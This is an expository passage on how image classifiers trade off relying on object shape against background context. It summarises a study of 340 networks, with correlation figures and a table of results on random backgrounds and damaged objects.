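All of these methods assume that the classifier works better when it ignores the background. Suppose fog makes the shape reading correct only 60% of the time, while grass still agrees with the label in 90% of photographs. Using grass then raises accuracy from 60% to 90%. In a country where cows and grass are unrelated, using grass would reduce accuracy to 50%.

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, measured this trade-off in 340 networks, half trained on objects against coloured backgrounds and half on objects in scenes. They tested each network on clear objects against random backgrounds and on blurred or otherwise damaged objects against their usual backgrounds. Networks that did better on one test tended to do worse on the other, with correlations of −0.94 for the coloured backgrounds and −0.88 for the scenes. IRM and group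 DRO improved accuracy on random backgrounds, but in the networks trained on coloured backgrounds they significantly reduced accuracy on damaged objects.

The second test favours networks that use the background, because the background always matches the object. In practice, the benefit of context depends on how often objects are hard to see and how reliably their surroundings indicate what they are.

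A separable representation can reduce the trade-off. If it keeps cow and grass separate, the classifier can follow the shape when the animal is clear and give more weight to the grass when it isn't. A classifier with an invariant representation can't do this, because the representation discards the grass. Ying and colleagues found that networks did better on the two tests combined when they kept object and background in separate subspaces and gave the object more weight. When they rotated the object subspace towards the background subspace in networks trained on scenes, accuracy on random backgrounds fell by 18% and accuracy on damaged objects rose by 6%.

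They then trained networks on two extra kinds of image. In one, the object appeared on a random background. In the other, the object was blacked out and the network had to name the background.

| Data and training | Random backgrounds | Damaged objects |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured backgrounds, ERM | 29.1% | 95.2% |
| Coloured backgrounds, extra images | 43.0% | 92.0% |
| Scenes, ERM | 35.4% | 71.9% |
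| Scenes, extra images | 36.8% | 73.9% |

With coloured backgrounds, the networks gained 14 points on one test and lost 3 on the other. With scenes, they improved slightly on both.

Representing both concepts takes more room than representing only whether a cow is present, which takes a single number. But the layers that compute that number can need a lot of capacity, because they have to recognize the animal in fog, behind fences and on unfamiliar ground. Detecting a large area of green takes only a few simple operations.
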